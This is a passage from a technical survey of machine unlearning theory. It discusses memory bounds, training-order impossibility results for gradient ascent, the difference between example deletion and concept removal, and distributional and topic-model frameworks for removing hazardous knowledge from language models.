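A language model can store far more information than a threshold can. Ten billion parameters at four bytes each hold 320 billion bits. That is still too little for the whole corpus, since a billion documents of 1,000 words each would take about five trillion bits even at five bits a word. But the model would need to store only enough to determine the reference model after each permitted request. Large networks memorise some of their training data. Radić and colleagues leave open whether a certified method could use that memorised material, and how large their bounds would be for modern architectures.

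Radić and colleagues count only what the model holds, while *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts everything the system stores, including side information. It studies the simpler task of deciding whether any classifier of a given type fits all the remaining data perfectly. For thresholds on a line, storing two data points is enough if data are only added, but a system that must handle any number of deletions needs memory proportional to the size of the dataset.

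For other classifiers, the memory required is at least the smaller of the dataset's size and the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of examples can keep revealing something new about the right classifier. Limiting the number of deletions to k lowers the requirement, but for linear classifiers in d dimensions it still grows roughly as d^k. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues can also reduce the central memory by giving each user a small record to return with a deletion request. That might work for a hospital's patients, but it seems impractical for the people who wrote a billion web documents.

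### The order of training

A different obstacle is that two models trained on the same datasets in different orders can end up with different parameters. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study models trained in stages, as language models are when developers follow pretraining with several rounds of fine-tuning on smaller datasets. They ask whether a forget-only method with no information about the training order can bring both models to the reference model.

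Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. Training has two stages, each of which fits one dataset while a penalty keeps the parameters near where the previous stage left them. Training on dataset A and then B gives a different model from training on B and then A. To remove the same forget set from both models, gradient ascent then changes their parameters step by step to increase the loss on that set.

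Suppose the correct label for a forget example is 0 and the two models predict 1.0 and 1.1. The slope of the squared error is twice the prediction, so with a step size of 0.05 each step raises both predictions by 10 per cent. After 50 steps, the predictions are about 117 and 129, and the gap between them has grown from 0.1 to nearly 12.

With many parameters, the difference between the two models after t steps is

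Δ_t = (I + M)^t · Δ_0, where M = (2η/k) · XᵀX.

Here Δ_0 is the difference before unlearning, η is the step size, k is the number of forget examples and X is the table of their inputs. Any part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget examples grows at every step, and the rest stays the same. Yu and colleagues prove that, for data from continuous distributions, some part of the difference almost certainly affects those predictions. After enough steps, the average squared gap between the models' predictions on test data is therefore at least a constant times (1 + ρ)^(2t) for some positive ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the factor after 50 steps is about 14,000. When the gap is that large, the two models cannot both be close to the same reference model.

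The theorem still holds if each history has its own reference model, which might be the case because retraining also depends on order. The two reference models would be a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models grows without limit, so at least one unlearned model must end up far from its own reference model.

A better objection is that unlimited gradient ascent would move even a single model away from any target, as the prediction of 117 shows. The theorem therefore depends on gradient ascent being unstable as well as on the order of training. A developer would normally stop the ascent much earlier.

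Exact unlearning is possible in linear regression. Zhao, Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, show that a Newton step using the curvature of the retain-set loss lands exactly on the reference model. The system in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) fits a ridge-regression layer on top of a frozen model and stores two running totals of the data. These totals do not depend on the order in which examples are added or removed, so the layer after a deletion is identical to a retrained one. In both cases, the model minimises a single loss over all the data, and the method has information that gradient ascent on the forget set lacks.

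### Four orders of the same fine-tuning data

Yu and colleagues then tested whether the order of training data matters in language models after only a little unlearning. They fine-tuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between about 1 and 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets: general instructions, questions and answers about invented authors, school mathematics problems, and 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests. They put the refusals, which were the forget set, first, second, third or fourth and kept the other datasets in the same order.

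The four histories in this design are identical once the refusals are left out, so they have the same reference model, apart from random variation. Any large difference between the unlearned models therefore means that most of them do not match that reference model.

Each of the 20 fine-tuned models went through one pass of unlearning with each of three methods: gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and SimNPO. NPO makes smaller updates as the model becomes less likely than its original version to give the unwanted answer. SimNPO works similarly but without that comparison.

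The order of fine-tuning had a large effect. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusal phrases by 14.9 when the refusals had come first, and by only 2.9 when they had come last. Unlearning also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, and the loss varied by over 20 per cent between orders. For two of the base models, some fine-tuned versions made nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps, so a developer could not have foreseen the difference by comparing their answers.

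Forgetting was usually slowest when the model had just learned the forget set. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect, and it appears in 13 of the 15 combinations of base model and method. In the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent and NPO even made the refusal phrases more likely when the model had learned the refusals last.

The numbers for the larger models come from single training runs, because each set of runs took a lot of compute. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found the same pattern. The differences between seeds were small at first and grew during unlearning. They did not train the reference model, so the experiments measure how far the unlearned models are from one another, but not how far each is from its target.

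A smaller experiment bears more closely on removing knowledge. Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They tried all six training orders, each time applying gradient ascent afterward to one of the compliant wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, the other compliant wording also became less likely. With 40 prompts and one model this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the same method can remove an idea from one model and only one wording of it from another.

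Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: matching the reference model, using only the forget set, and working without knowledge of the training history. The theorem proves this for gradient ascent in linear regression, and the experiments make it plausible for the other methods and for language models.

### Ways around the limits

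The developer of a language model can avoid most of these results by using the data it already has. The results of Radić and colleagues do not cover methods that use the retain set. Yu and colleagues exempt those methods too, along with methods that prepare for deletion during training and certified methods with greater access. Keeping the corpus also satisfies the memory bounds of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, and storage is cheap, since a billion 1,000-word documents take up about six terabytes. The main expense is computation. Someone who downloads a model's weights without its corpus will find the limits harder to avoid.

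Many unlearning methods for language models fall between these cases. They add a sample of retained text, often about as large as the forget set, to limit damage to the rest of the model. In the threshold example, if a method is given a random tenth of the retained points, it has only a one-in-ten chance of having the exact point that retraining would return. But the leftmost positive point in the sample is on average about nine points too far to the right, which is about 1 per cent of the line. A modest sample can therefore give a useful model even though it rarely gives the reference model.

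Radić and colleagues accept that forget-only methods can work. They attribute past successes to harmless deletion requests, models that change little after a deletion, substitutes for the retain set, or a weaker standard than closeness to the reference model. A developer who relies on one of these needs evidence that it applies to their model, because no guarantee covers every case.

A developer also knows its own training history. The method in *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It worked well even when the model had seen the forget data long before training ended, although checkpoints saved after that exposure were less useful. The method suits a dataset introduced at a known point in training, but documents about a hazardous topic are usually scattered through the pretraining corpus, so only a checkpoint from near the start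 would predate them all.

Yu and colleagues' results may not apply to pretraining. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base model's weights fixed, so the forget set was never part of pretraining. Pretraining also mixes its documents together instead of presenting one subject at a time, so the order of stages may matter less.

Knowledge from pretraining may be harder to remove than knowledge from fine-tuning. According to *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which examines models that handle both images and text, simply reversing the fine-tuning may undo knowledge acquired that way, whereas pretraining knowledge may be deeply entangled with other useful knowledge. The recency effect, however, suggests that pretraining knowledge is easier to remove, since pretraining comes before every stage of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning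 results cannot show which effect is stronger.

Another reply is to adopt the weaker guarantee of Lu and colleagues, which protects only against an observer who sees what the system has stored. Under this guarantee, the support vector machine stops being a problem. The system stores only the points that determine the boundary, and when a user deletes one of them, it retrains on the others. Retraining on all the remaining data might bring in a point that the system had discarded, but the observer cannot know that the point existed. Deleting a discarded point requires no work.

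This guarantee protects the deleted data but does not ensure accuracy. A system that stored only the leftmost positive point on a line would have no positive points left after deleting it, and would classify everything as negative. To stay accurate after deletions, a system must store spare examples. For linear classification with T examples in d dimensions, the algorithm by Lu and colleagues stores on the order of d·T^κ·log T examples. The designer chooses κ between 0 and 1, and a larger κ allows more deletions. With a billion examples, ten dimensions, κ = 1/2 and all constants equal to 1, the algorithm stores about 6.5 million examples, or less than 1 per cent of the data. With ten billion dimensions, the formula gives more examples than the dataset contains, so the algorithm saves no storage.

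Another reason the weaker observer helps little with an ordinary language model is that free deletions are possible only for data the trained model hardly depends on, and pretraining uses every document. Unless a much smaller corpus would have produced nearly the same model, no small subset can stand in for the full dataset, and the requirement is about as strict as before. To benefit, a developer would have to build training around such a subset from the start.

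## The case that the theory answers a different question

The limits on forget-only methods concern how closely a method can match the reference model. Some researchers object that a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge should often try to match a different model.

### A perfect deletion that leaves the fact in place

Suppose 10,000 documents in a billion-document corpus state the same dangerous fact in different words. A developer finds 100 of them and submits them as the forget set. The reference model is the one retraining would produce from the rest of the corpus, including the other 9,900 documents, so it could still output the fact. A perfect unlearning method, with ε and δ both equal to zero, therefore returns a model that can output the fact too.

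The ridge-regression model from the previous section, with its one coefficient per category, gives a rough estimate of this. If all k examples in a category carry the label +1, the coefficient is k/(k + 1). If each document is one example and the coefficient measures how firmly the model holds the fact, 10,000 documents give a coefficient of 0.99990. Deleting 100 of them lowers it by about one millionth. To bring it down to 0.91, the developer would have to delete all but ten documents. A language model usually needs more repetition than the ridge model to learn a fact, so it would lose the fact sooner, but the remaining 9,900 documents still provide a lot of repetition.

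A developer could even satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality for this request by leaving the coefficient alone and always adding enough noise. To hide a change of one millionth with ε = 1 and δ = 10^−9, the formula for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of about six and a half millionths. A request for 100 documents was also within the capacity of every method in the billion-document comparison, including private training, which never changes the model after a request. So a developer can fully meet the theoretical requirement and release a model from which users can still learn the fact.

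Reference models in real experiments also reproduce more of the deleted information than people expect. TOFU, a standard test of unlearning, uses questions and answers about invented authors, and the method must remove some of these examples, called the forget set. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a model that had never trained on the forget set still gave the "forgotten" information in a considerable share of its answers. Because the people are invented, the model could not have learned these facts from other documents. The remaining examples probably resembled the deleted ones closely enough for the model to guess.

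The theorems differ from the developer's task in which model counts as success, what the request specifies, and what counts as accuracy.

### Which model counts as success

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish training, which lowers the loss on a fixed list of examples, from learning, which makes the model better at new examples from the same source. Example deletion reverses the training on the listed examples, but concept removal has to reverse the learning, which also affects how the model performs on examples outside the list.

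Their definition of concept removal keeps the form of the older one and changes the reference model. Let S be the training set, C the full concept set and U the forget set, which is part or all of C. As before, A is the training algorithm and Ā the unlearning algorithm, which may consult the training data. The two goals are then

example deletion: Ā(U, A(S), S) ≈ A(S∖U)

concept removal: Ā(U, A(S), S) ≈ A(S∖C)

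where ≈ means that the two distributions of models are nearly indistinguishable. Triantafillou and colleagues deliberately leave the exact measure of closeness open. In the example, A(S∖U) saw 9,900 documents that teach the fact and A(S∖C) saw none.

The distance between these two targets depends on how the examples influence the model. An example's memorisation score is the probability that the model gets it right when it is in the training data, minus the probability when it is left out. Cross-influence is the same difference measured on another example. If the forget set scores low on both, as with the 100 documents, deleting it should leave the model as it was. Rare or mislabelled examples tend to have high memorisation scores, so a model may well get them wrong after they are deleted. Concept removal should bring the model down to the level of one that was never trained on the concept,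 whatever the scores.

Differential privacy gives the clearest contrast. A privately trained model needs no change when someone deletes a single record. But the same model may have learned a general pattern well from all its records together, and removing that pattern would take a large change.

Yoon and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but reserve the word "unlearning" for example deletion. They would name other interventions by their effects. Gradient ascent and NPO are suppression, because they lower the probability of chosen outputs. Methods that scramble the model's internal representations of a topic are obfuscation. Replacing one fact with another is editing, and training the model to decline a question is refusal. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), also sorts methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression, although its formal target for both is the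 retrained model.

Yoon and colleagues' main example is a skill. A company trains its model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and later has to remove their influence. If these reasoning traces raised the share of new problems the model can solve from 40 to 70 per cent, retraining without them would return it to 40 per cent, and an exact deletion must do the same. If the company merely trained the model to refuse the questions in the traces, the model would pass any test built from those questions but would still solve 70 per cent of new problems.

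The same standard can therefore require removing more than a developer wants or less, depending on what the retain set teaches. It takes away a general ability that nobody considers dangerous in the case of the traces, but leaves the danger in place in the case of the dangerous fact. Yoon and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that a method designed to preserve the mathematical skill may be very useful but has not unlearned the traces.

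Yoon and colleagues see the removal of a topic as a matter of policy, while Triantafillou and colleagues treat it as a question about training data with its own reference model. The two views are compatible if someone first decides, as a matter of policy, which documents count as teaching the topic. The model trained without those documents is then a definite target.

### Removing information and limiting outputs

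Removing the right data may not stop a model from producing unwanted outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, so the model is already what perfect deletion of those pictures would produce. Yet it can still generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse on request, because the licensed images include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

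This is a single demonstration and does not show how often such outputs occur. It also involves two separate problems. The photographs show the character, so they belong to the full concept set, and a developer who deleted them as well would have a better chance of success. The forget set was based on copyright law, so it did not cover the whole concept.

Other cases would remain even if every relevant document were removed. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that never saw data about a particular person but learned from many similar people. When a user supplies the person's address and demographic details, the model infers their health status. A user can also paste a deleted document into the prompt, and the model can reason about it as if it had never been removed. No theorem about how close the two models are rules out either case, since the reference model would do the same.

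Limiting outputs can even require the knowledge that removal would destroy. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, so some part of the system must have learned what he looks like. Bogen and colleagues suspect that interested parties often care most about controlling outputs, and they suggest that researchers who hope to influence policy concentrate on that. Their advice suits a company that runs its own model behind filters, but it is much less help to a developer who publishes the weights, because whoever downloads them decides whether to use a filter. What remains in the weights then matters more.

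### Documents and the ideas they stand for

A deletion request names documents, but a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge is targeting a concept. As *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes, the forget set is finite, but the forgetting has to hold for every paraphrase and indirect question about the target facts. The model also has to keep all its other knowledge, which nobody can list. If the target is the Challenger disaster, the model should lose the facts of the accident but keep other facts about the shuttle and about the later loss of Columbia.

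The forget set may not specify what the developer wants to remove. Two developers with identical models and corpora could submit the same 100 papers on a technique for altering one virus, when one wants to remove only that technique and the other wants to remove all research on the virus. Their reference models differ, but an unlearning method receives the same inputs from both, so it cannot satisfy both. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a forget set smaller than the full concept set does not uniquely specify the concept.

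This resembles the collisions that Radić and colleagues use against forget-only methods, where two datasets lead to the same trained model. Access to the retain set solves their problem but not this one, because the missing information here is what the developer intends. Example deletion avoids the issue, since a list of documents fixes S∖U completely. A developer can supply examples from both sides of the boundary. Experiments in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* suggest that this helps, since methods that had appeared to fail began to work once the training data marked the boundary at the right level of detail.

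Requests that are too narrow or too broad both do damage. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data by Goel and colleagues (2024), in which deletion methods failed badly when the forget set held only some of the corrupted examples. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines the broad case by tracking gradient ascent on a forget set that mixes text the model had memorised with text it had never seen. Gradient ascent on the unseen text removed nothing and caused most of the damage to the model's other abilities.

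That second error is easy to make because researchers often start from a large pretrained model that somebody else built, without access to its training data. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the forget documents may therefore never have been in the training set. If they weren't, the reference model under the definition of example deletion is the original model, and the correct response is to change nothing, however much the model knows about the subject.

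In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing particular texts also removes what the model learned from them. They used three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic comments and material on biological weapons. For each forget set they built a surrogate, a set of texts that overlaps with it in meaning but not in wording. They made each surrogate by briefly training the model on the forget set, sampling text that it had become more confident about, and altering that text to move it further from the original.

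They then applied two common methods, NPO and RMU. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the forget text towards random values. In 61.1 per cent of the scenarios, average scores on the usual measures of forgetting differed by more than half a standard deviation between the forget set and its surrogate. The surrogate usually appeared less forgotten. For example, a model could appear to have forgotten a novel but show no notable forgetting of fan fiction based on it.

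The experiment supports the claim that good scores on the named documents can mislead a developer about whether the idea behind them has been removed. It does not show that the methods failed at example deletion. Jia and colleagues did not compare the methods with a retrained model because retraining takes too much compute, and such a model might have handled the fan fiction just as well. The surrogates are also artificial, and the threshold of half a standard deviation is modest.

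### What counts as accuracy

Sekhari and colleagues designed deletion capacity for organisations whose users withdraw their data. These organisations still want to serve the same population afterwards. For example, a hospital that deletes 50 patients' records still needs accurate diagnoses for patients with the same illnesses. It therefore makes sense to measure test loss on data from the same source as the deleted records.

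Under the same convention, hazardous knowledge counts towards a language model's measured performance. Suppose that a hazardous topic makes up 1 per cent of the test text, and that a method removes it so well that the average loss on that text rises by 1, which makes the correct next word typically about 2.7 times less probable. The overall test loss then rises by 0.01, which uses up the whole allowance even if the model is perfect on all other text. Under the out-of-distribution definition of Allouah and colleagues, with a test source that excludes the topic, the removal would add nothing to the test loss.

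For a narrow topic, the in-distribution convention does little harm. The 10,000 documents are 0.001 per cent of the corpus, so the same rise in loss on a matching share of the test text would add only 0.00001 to the average. But the average would rise just as little if the method wiped out harmless knowledge, such as an equally small field of vaccine research. The out-of-distribution definition has the same problem, because it also averages over everything the developer wants to keep. A developer would need separate tests of neighbouring subjects.

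The choice of accuracy measure also changes what an impossibility theorem means. In the proof by Regehr and colleagues, an opponent deletes every copy of one vector and leaves only zeros. If we treat the vector as a concept, the copies are its full concept set. The reference model is then retrained only on zeros, and the error of order (m/n)² that the theorem makes almost unavoidable comes from losing the vector. A developer who wanted to remove the vector would count that loss as success, and the retrained model makes no error on the zeros.

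### When the forget set is the full concept set

The objection is much weaker if the developer can find every document in the concept set. S∖U and S∖C are then the same, so the theorems apply to concept removal with m equal to the size of that set, as far as their assumptions hold.

In the earlier illustration with a strongly convex loss, the Newton step and resumed training both have enough capacity to remove one fact taught in 10,000 documents, but private training does not. For the whole hazardous topic, only resumed training has enough, and it needs the whole retain set. So under the theory, more methods can work for a narrow fact than for a field of knowledge, depending on how many documents teach the target. Finding all of those documents is a separate practical problem.

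Guarantees carry over to this case more readily than impossibility results do. A guarantee for every forget set of up to m documents also covers a concept set of that size. An impossibility theorem, however, depends on the most damaging forget set, and the documents about one subject may be much less damaging.

A developer can still learn something about concepts from the theory, as private training shows. Suppose that a model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without a group of 10,000 documents, whichever group is left out. One such group is the full concept set of the dangerous fact, so the model can contain hardly more information about the fact than a model trained without that set. The guarantee therefore does provide concept removal, but it also prevents the model from learning anything else, including harmless facts, that fewer than about 10,000 documents support. For a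 general-purpose model, that would be a very serious drawback.

Those who hold this position do not dismiss the theory. Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression and refusal are valuable, and object only to describing them in words that imply a deletion guarantee. They also reject the argument that retraining a large model is too expensive to serve as a standard. In their view, a researcher who cannot retrain should name the best available substitute, such as a checkpoint from before the model saw the data, and say what it fails to capture. Triantafillou and colleagues stay even closer to the theory, because they define concept removal by using its definition of unlearning with a different reference model.

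They state that their definition works only if there is a well-defined set of documents whose removal would give a meaningful reference model. A general capability may have no such set. Their example is edge detection, which an image model can learn from many different kinds of picture. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale of difficulty that runs from identifiable data points, through knowledge spread across many documents, to abilities that arise when a model combines several basic skills.

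Barez and colleagues warn that a model may reconstruct a deleted chemical synthesis route from harmless knowledge it kept. Bogen and colleagues note that school chemistry contains enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. A developer could therefore delete every document about a poison and still have a model that can work out its formula. Deleting school chemistry as well might prevent this, but it would also remove knowledge that millions of people use for ordinary purposes.

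## The case for a new theory of removing concepts

Nobody can list every document that teaches a hazardous subject, so a theory that requires such a list is hard to apply to removing that subject. A third group of theorists seeks exact proofs without the list. They describe the unwanted subject as a probability distribution over texts, or build a simple language model from explicit topics, and then work out what deletion can achieve.

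### A topic as a probability distribution

*Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025), an early version of *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, starts from two distributions. The unwanted one, p₁, gives the probability of each text that a source on the unwanted topic might produce. The wanted one, p₂, does the same for everything the developer means to keep. The training data contain samples from both. The developer deletes some of the unwanted samples and wants the distribution of the remaining data, p, to be far from p₁ and close to p₂.

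They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples x from q. It is the extra loss that a predictor suffers if it assumes that data come from p when they really come from q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The edited data meet the definition at levels a and b if

KL(p₁‖p) ≥ a (removal) and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ b (preservation).

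Deleting 100 of the 10,000 documents that state a dangerous fact can satisfy the (ε, δ) guarantee perfectly, but it hardly moves the edited data away from p₁, so it would fall short of any demanding removal level.

The preservation condition is not enough by itself. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), which develops a similar theory for generative models, points out that a model can be very close to the wanted distribution and still leak unwanted material. Suppose a model produces ordinary text 99 per cent of the time and hazardous text 1 per cent of the time, and the two never overlap. Its distance from ordinary text is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and its distance from hazardous text is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Reducing the leak to one text in a million would require a removal level of about 13.8.

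### How many samples have to go

The simplest example in the paper uses two bell curves of standard deviation 1, one for the unwanted topic, centred on 0, and one for the wanted topic, centred on 0.5. The training data are 1,000 samples from each. The model is a bell curve of the same width fitted to the remaining data, so only its centre can change. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centres, so the two topics are 0.125 apart.

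With nothing deleted, the fitted centre is 0.25 and the removal distance is 0.031. Deleting all the unwanted samples moves the centre to 0.5 and the removal distance to 0.125. If the developer would settle for half that distance, the centre has to reach about 0.354. Random deletion leaves the average of the remaining unwanted samples at about 0, so the centre reaches 0.354 after about 590 deletions.

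Selective removal deletes the unwanted samples that lie furthest from the average of the wanted ones. Most of these are low numbers, so deleting them raises the average of the unwanted samples that remain. After about 130 deletions the remaining 870 average 0.18, and the fitted centre is again 0.354. The figures are somewhat higher in Allouah and colleagues' simulations, where random removal deletes 65 per cent of the unwanted samples and selective removal deletes 18 per cent.

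Their theorems show that, ignoring constants, bringing the preservation distance down to b takes n₁(1 − √b) random deletions out of n₁ unwanted samples, but only n₁(1 − b^(1/4)) selective ones. If b is 0.0001, random deletion can leave 1 per cent of the unwanted samples and selective deletion can leave 10 per cent. The KL divergence grows with the square of the leftover samples' pull, which under random deletion is proportional to their number. Selective deletion also leaves samples closer to the wanted centre, at a distance that shrinks roughly in proportion to their number, so the divergence falls with the fourth power of that number.

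The proofs show less than the simulations do. Even if the developer deletes every unwanted sample, the bounds guarantee only half of the removal distance actually achieved. The simplified formula for selective deletion also applies only to large requests. In the example above, the developer would have to delete about two-thirds of the unwanted samples before the formula applied, although deleting 13 per cent was enough.

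Allouah and colleagues also tried selective deletion on real data, retraining a small classifier from scratch after each round of deletions. The table gives the share of unwanted samples they had to delete to reach a target. For the bell curves, the target was half the removal distance that full deletion achieves. For the real data, it was half the classifier's original score on the unwanted class.

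| Unwanted data | Random deletion | Best selective rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve close to the wanted one | 65% | 18% |
| Bell curve far from the wanted one | 65% | 50% |
| Online comments containing common swear words | 100% | 85% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% |
| Pictures of cats | 80% | 50% |

Selection helps less when the two distributions are far apart, because nearly all the unwanted samples are then about equally far from the wanted ones. It also helped less on real data than in the best simulated case. A classifier trained to spot toxic comments caught about 88 per cent of those with swear words, and removing comments with swear words from the training data barely changed that figure until about 80 per cent of them were gone. Performance on the other data held up well in all three tests, except that it dropped sharply when every comment with a swear word was removed.

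Halving a score is a modest goal when the knowledge is dangerous. The tests are also easier in one respect than removing knowledge from a language model. Deleting all the spam from a spam filter's training data is certain to work, because a filter that has never seen a message labelled as spam won't learn to use that label. But a language model that has never read about a particular poison may still have learned the chemistry behind it, so deleting every text about the poison may not be enough.

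### The frontier between removal and preservation

Deleting every unwanted sample leaves only wanted data, so the removal distance is KL(p₁‖p₂) and the preservation distance is zero. This corresponds to the reference model that Triantafillou and colleagues propose for concept removal, retrained without the full concept set. To go further, a developer has to push the edited data away from the wanted data as well. For bell curves of equal width, Allouah and colleagues prove that the smallest preservation distance is

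b = (√a − √KL(p₁‖p₂))² for any a above KL(p₁‖p₂).

In the example, raising the removal distance from 0.125 to 0.5 means moving the fitted centre to 1.0, half a unit past the wanted centre, which gives a preservation distance of 0.125. How much a developer can remove without increasing the preservation distance therefore depends on how different the topic is from everything else.

Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the KL divergence with a test. An observer receives a sample and has to decide which of two distributions it came from. Every decision rule has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate, and the lowest miss rate possible at each false-alarm rate shows how easy the distributions are to tell apart. Pandey and Kulkarni require the edited data to be at least as easy to distinguish from the unwanted data as two standard bell curves whose centres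 are D₁ apart. The edited data must also be at least as hard to distinguish from the wanted data as two such curves D₂ apart. If Δ is the distance between the unwanted and wanted centres in standard deviations, the best achievable combinations satisfy

D₁ = Δ + D₂.

For Gaussian distributions, this is the same frontier as before in different units. The new definition implies the old one. Pandey and Kulkarni also work out which edited distributions are possible in other settings, such as word counts that follow a Poisson distribution and signals with infinitely many parameters. Their guarantee limits how much the average of any bounded measurement can change, whereas the KL version concerns only the log-loss.

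The test also shows that when two topics overlap, even fully cleaned data can closely resemble the unwanted data. With Δ = 0.5, an observer who sees one sample from either the unwanted data or the fully cleaned data can correctly guess which it came from about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Pandey and Kulkarni then show that random and selective deletion fall short of the frontier. Both rules can guarantee removal of at most Δ − D₂, because the remaining unwanted samples pull the fitted centre back towards the unwanted side and the finite sample adds some error. In the example, after 65 per cent of the unwanted samples are deleted at random, the pull is about 0.13 and the allowance for sampling error, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 0.12. Together these give D₂ = 0.25 and a guaranteed D₁ of 0.25, while the frontier allows D₁ = 0.75 at the same D₂.

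They call this shortfall an information-computation gap, a term for cases where the data are sufficient to solve a problem but no known fast algorithm solves it. They show the gap only for these two rules, and in the example another rule that takes just as little compute closes it. If the developer deletes every unwanted sample below 0.5, about 309 remain, with an average of 1.14, and the fitted centre moves to 0.65. That gives D₁ = 0.65 and D₂ = 0.15, which is on the frontier apart from sampling error. Allouah and colleagues simulated a similar rule, which deletes samples that are both typical of the unwanted data and unlike the wanted data. It beat the distance rule when few samples were deleted but removed too much when many were.

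This calculation also exposes a weakness in the model behind the frontier. The model represents data as a bell curve of fixed width, which captures only the average, so data that still contain 309 unwanted samples count as more thoroughly unlearned than data that contain none. A language model can learn from individual documents, so a developer who left 31 per cent of the hazardous ones in the corpus would have little reason to feel reassured.

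The comparison between the two rules is also unsettled. Pandey and Kulkarni can prove that selective deletion has the better preservation guarantee only if the centres are far enough apart and it removes at least about half of the unwanted samples. But the simulations show the largest savings when the centres are close. The bounds are probably too loose to show an advantage in that case.

### What a model learns from the edited data

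Conditions on data matter to a developer only through the model that someone trains on them. Allouah and colleagues link the two for a predictor that receives an input x, such as a question, and returns probabilities for the answer y. They assume that the predictor reaches the lowest possible loss on the edited data. Its loss on the wanted data is then at most b above the best possible. Its loss on the unwanted data exceeds the best possible by

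KL(p₁‖p) − KL(p₁ˣ‖pˣ),

where p₁ˣ and pˣ are the distributions of the inputs alone. The subtraction takes out whatever part of the distance comes from the questions and leaves the part that comes from the answers.

For hazardous facts, the subtraction can reduce the guaranteed increase in loss to zero. Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus of a billion teach a dangerous fact, no other document touches on the question, and a developer deletes all but ten of them. If the documents that teach the fact share no text with the rest, the deletion raises the distance KL(p₁‖p) from about 11.5 to 18.4. But it also makes the question 1,000 times rarer, which raises the subtracted term by the same amount. The two terms are equal, so the guaranteed increase is zero. The ten remaining documents give the same answer as before, so an ideal predictor would learn the fact from them as well as from 10,000.

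Real models usually need more repetition than that, so the deletion might work in practice, but the theorem would not explain why. The guarantee is more meaningful when training on the unwanted data leads to different answers than training on the rest, as with biased labels or false claims. Removing such data is a realistic goal for many developers, but it is a different task from removing true but dangerous knowledge.

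The conditions are also hard to check on a language model. *Temper-Then-Tilt* notes that nobody can compute such distances for these models, because the averages run over every possible text.

### From edited data to an edited model

A developer who has decided which documents to delete still has a model trained on all of them. Pandey and Kulkarni say explicitly that they address only the choice of data. They leave updating the model to retraining or an existing method of example deletion, and give no guarantee about the result. The older theorems therefore still apply to that step, with a smaller forget set.

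The size of the reduction determines which certified methods can be used. In the earlier illustration, the hazardous topic filled ten million documents, and the Newton step could delete about a million under the sharper analysis. The real-data experiments needed to delete 50 to 85 per cent of the unwanted samples, which would be 5 to 8.5 million documents. The most favourable simulation needed 18 per cent, which would still be 1.8 million. Of the certified methods in that comparison, only resumed training has enough capacity for any of these deletions.

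Selective deletion may also slow resumed training, because it picks out the documents least like the wanted data. Allouah and colleagues showed that even one such example can make resumed training take longer than retraining. But smaller requests usually take less computation, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for a language model.

The framework also assumes that somebody has already sorted the samples into unwanted and wanted. Pandey and Kulkarni list this as a limitation and say that finding the unwanted samples may itself be hard. In concept removal, finding them is most of the task. If the developer has found 100 of 10,000 hazardous documents, the other 9,900 remain among the wanted samples, and the preservation condition requires the developer to stay close to data that include them.

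A selection rule also needs a way to measure how similar two texts are. In the tests on comments and text messages, Allouah and colleagues compared weighted word counts. Two documents that explain the same procedure in different words could be far apart on that measure. Pandey and Kulkarni leave open how their guarantees would change if the data were represented differently.

### A language model made of topics

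*Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks* (Wei, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about a trained model, and not only its data, for topic models, a much simpler kind of language model that ignores the order of words. Each of r topics is a list of probabilities over a vocabulary of n words. Each of the m training documents mixes the topics in its own proportions, and its words are random draws from that mixture. Training has to recover the n-by-r table of topics from the documents alone.

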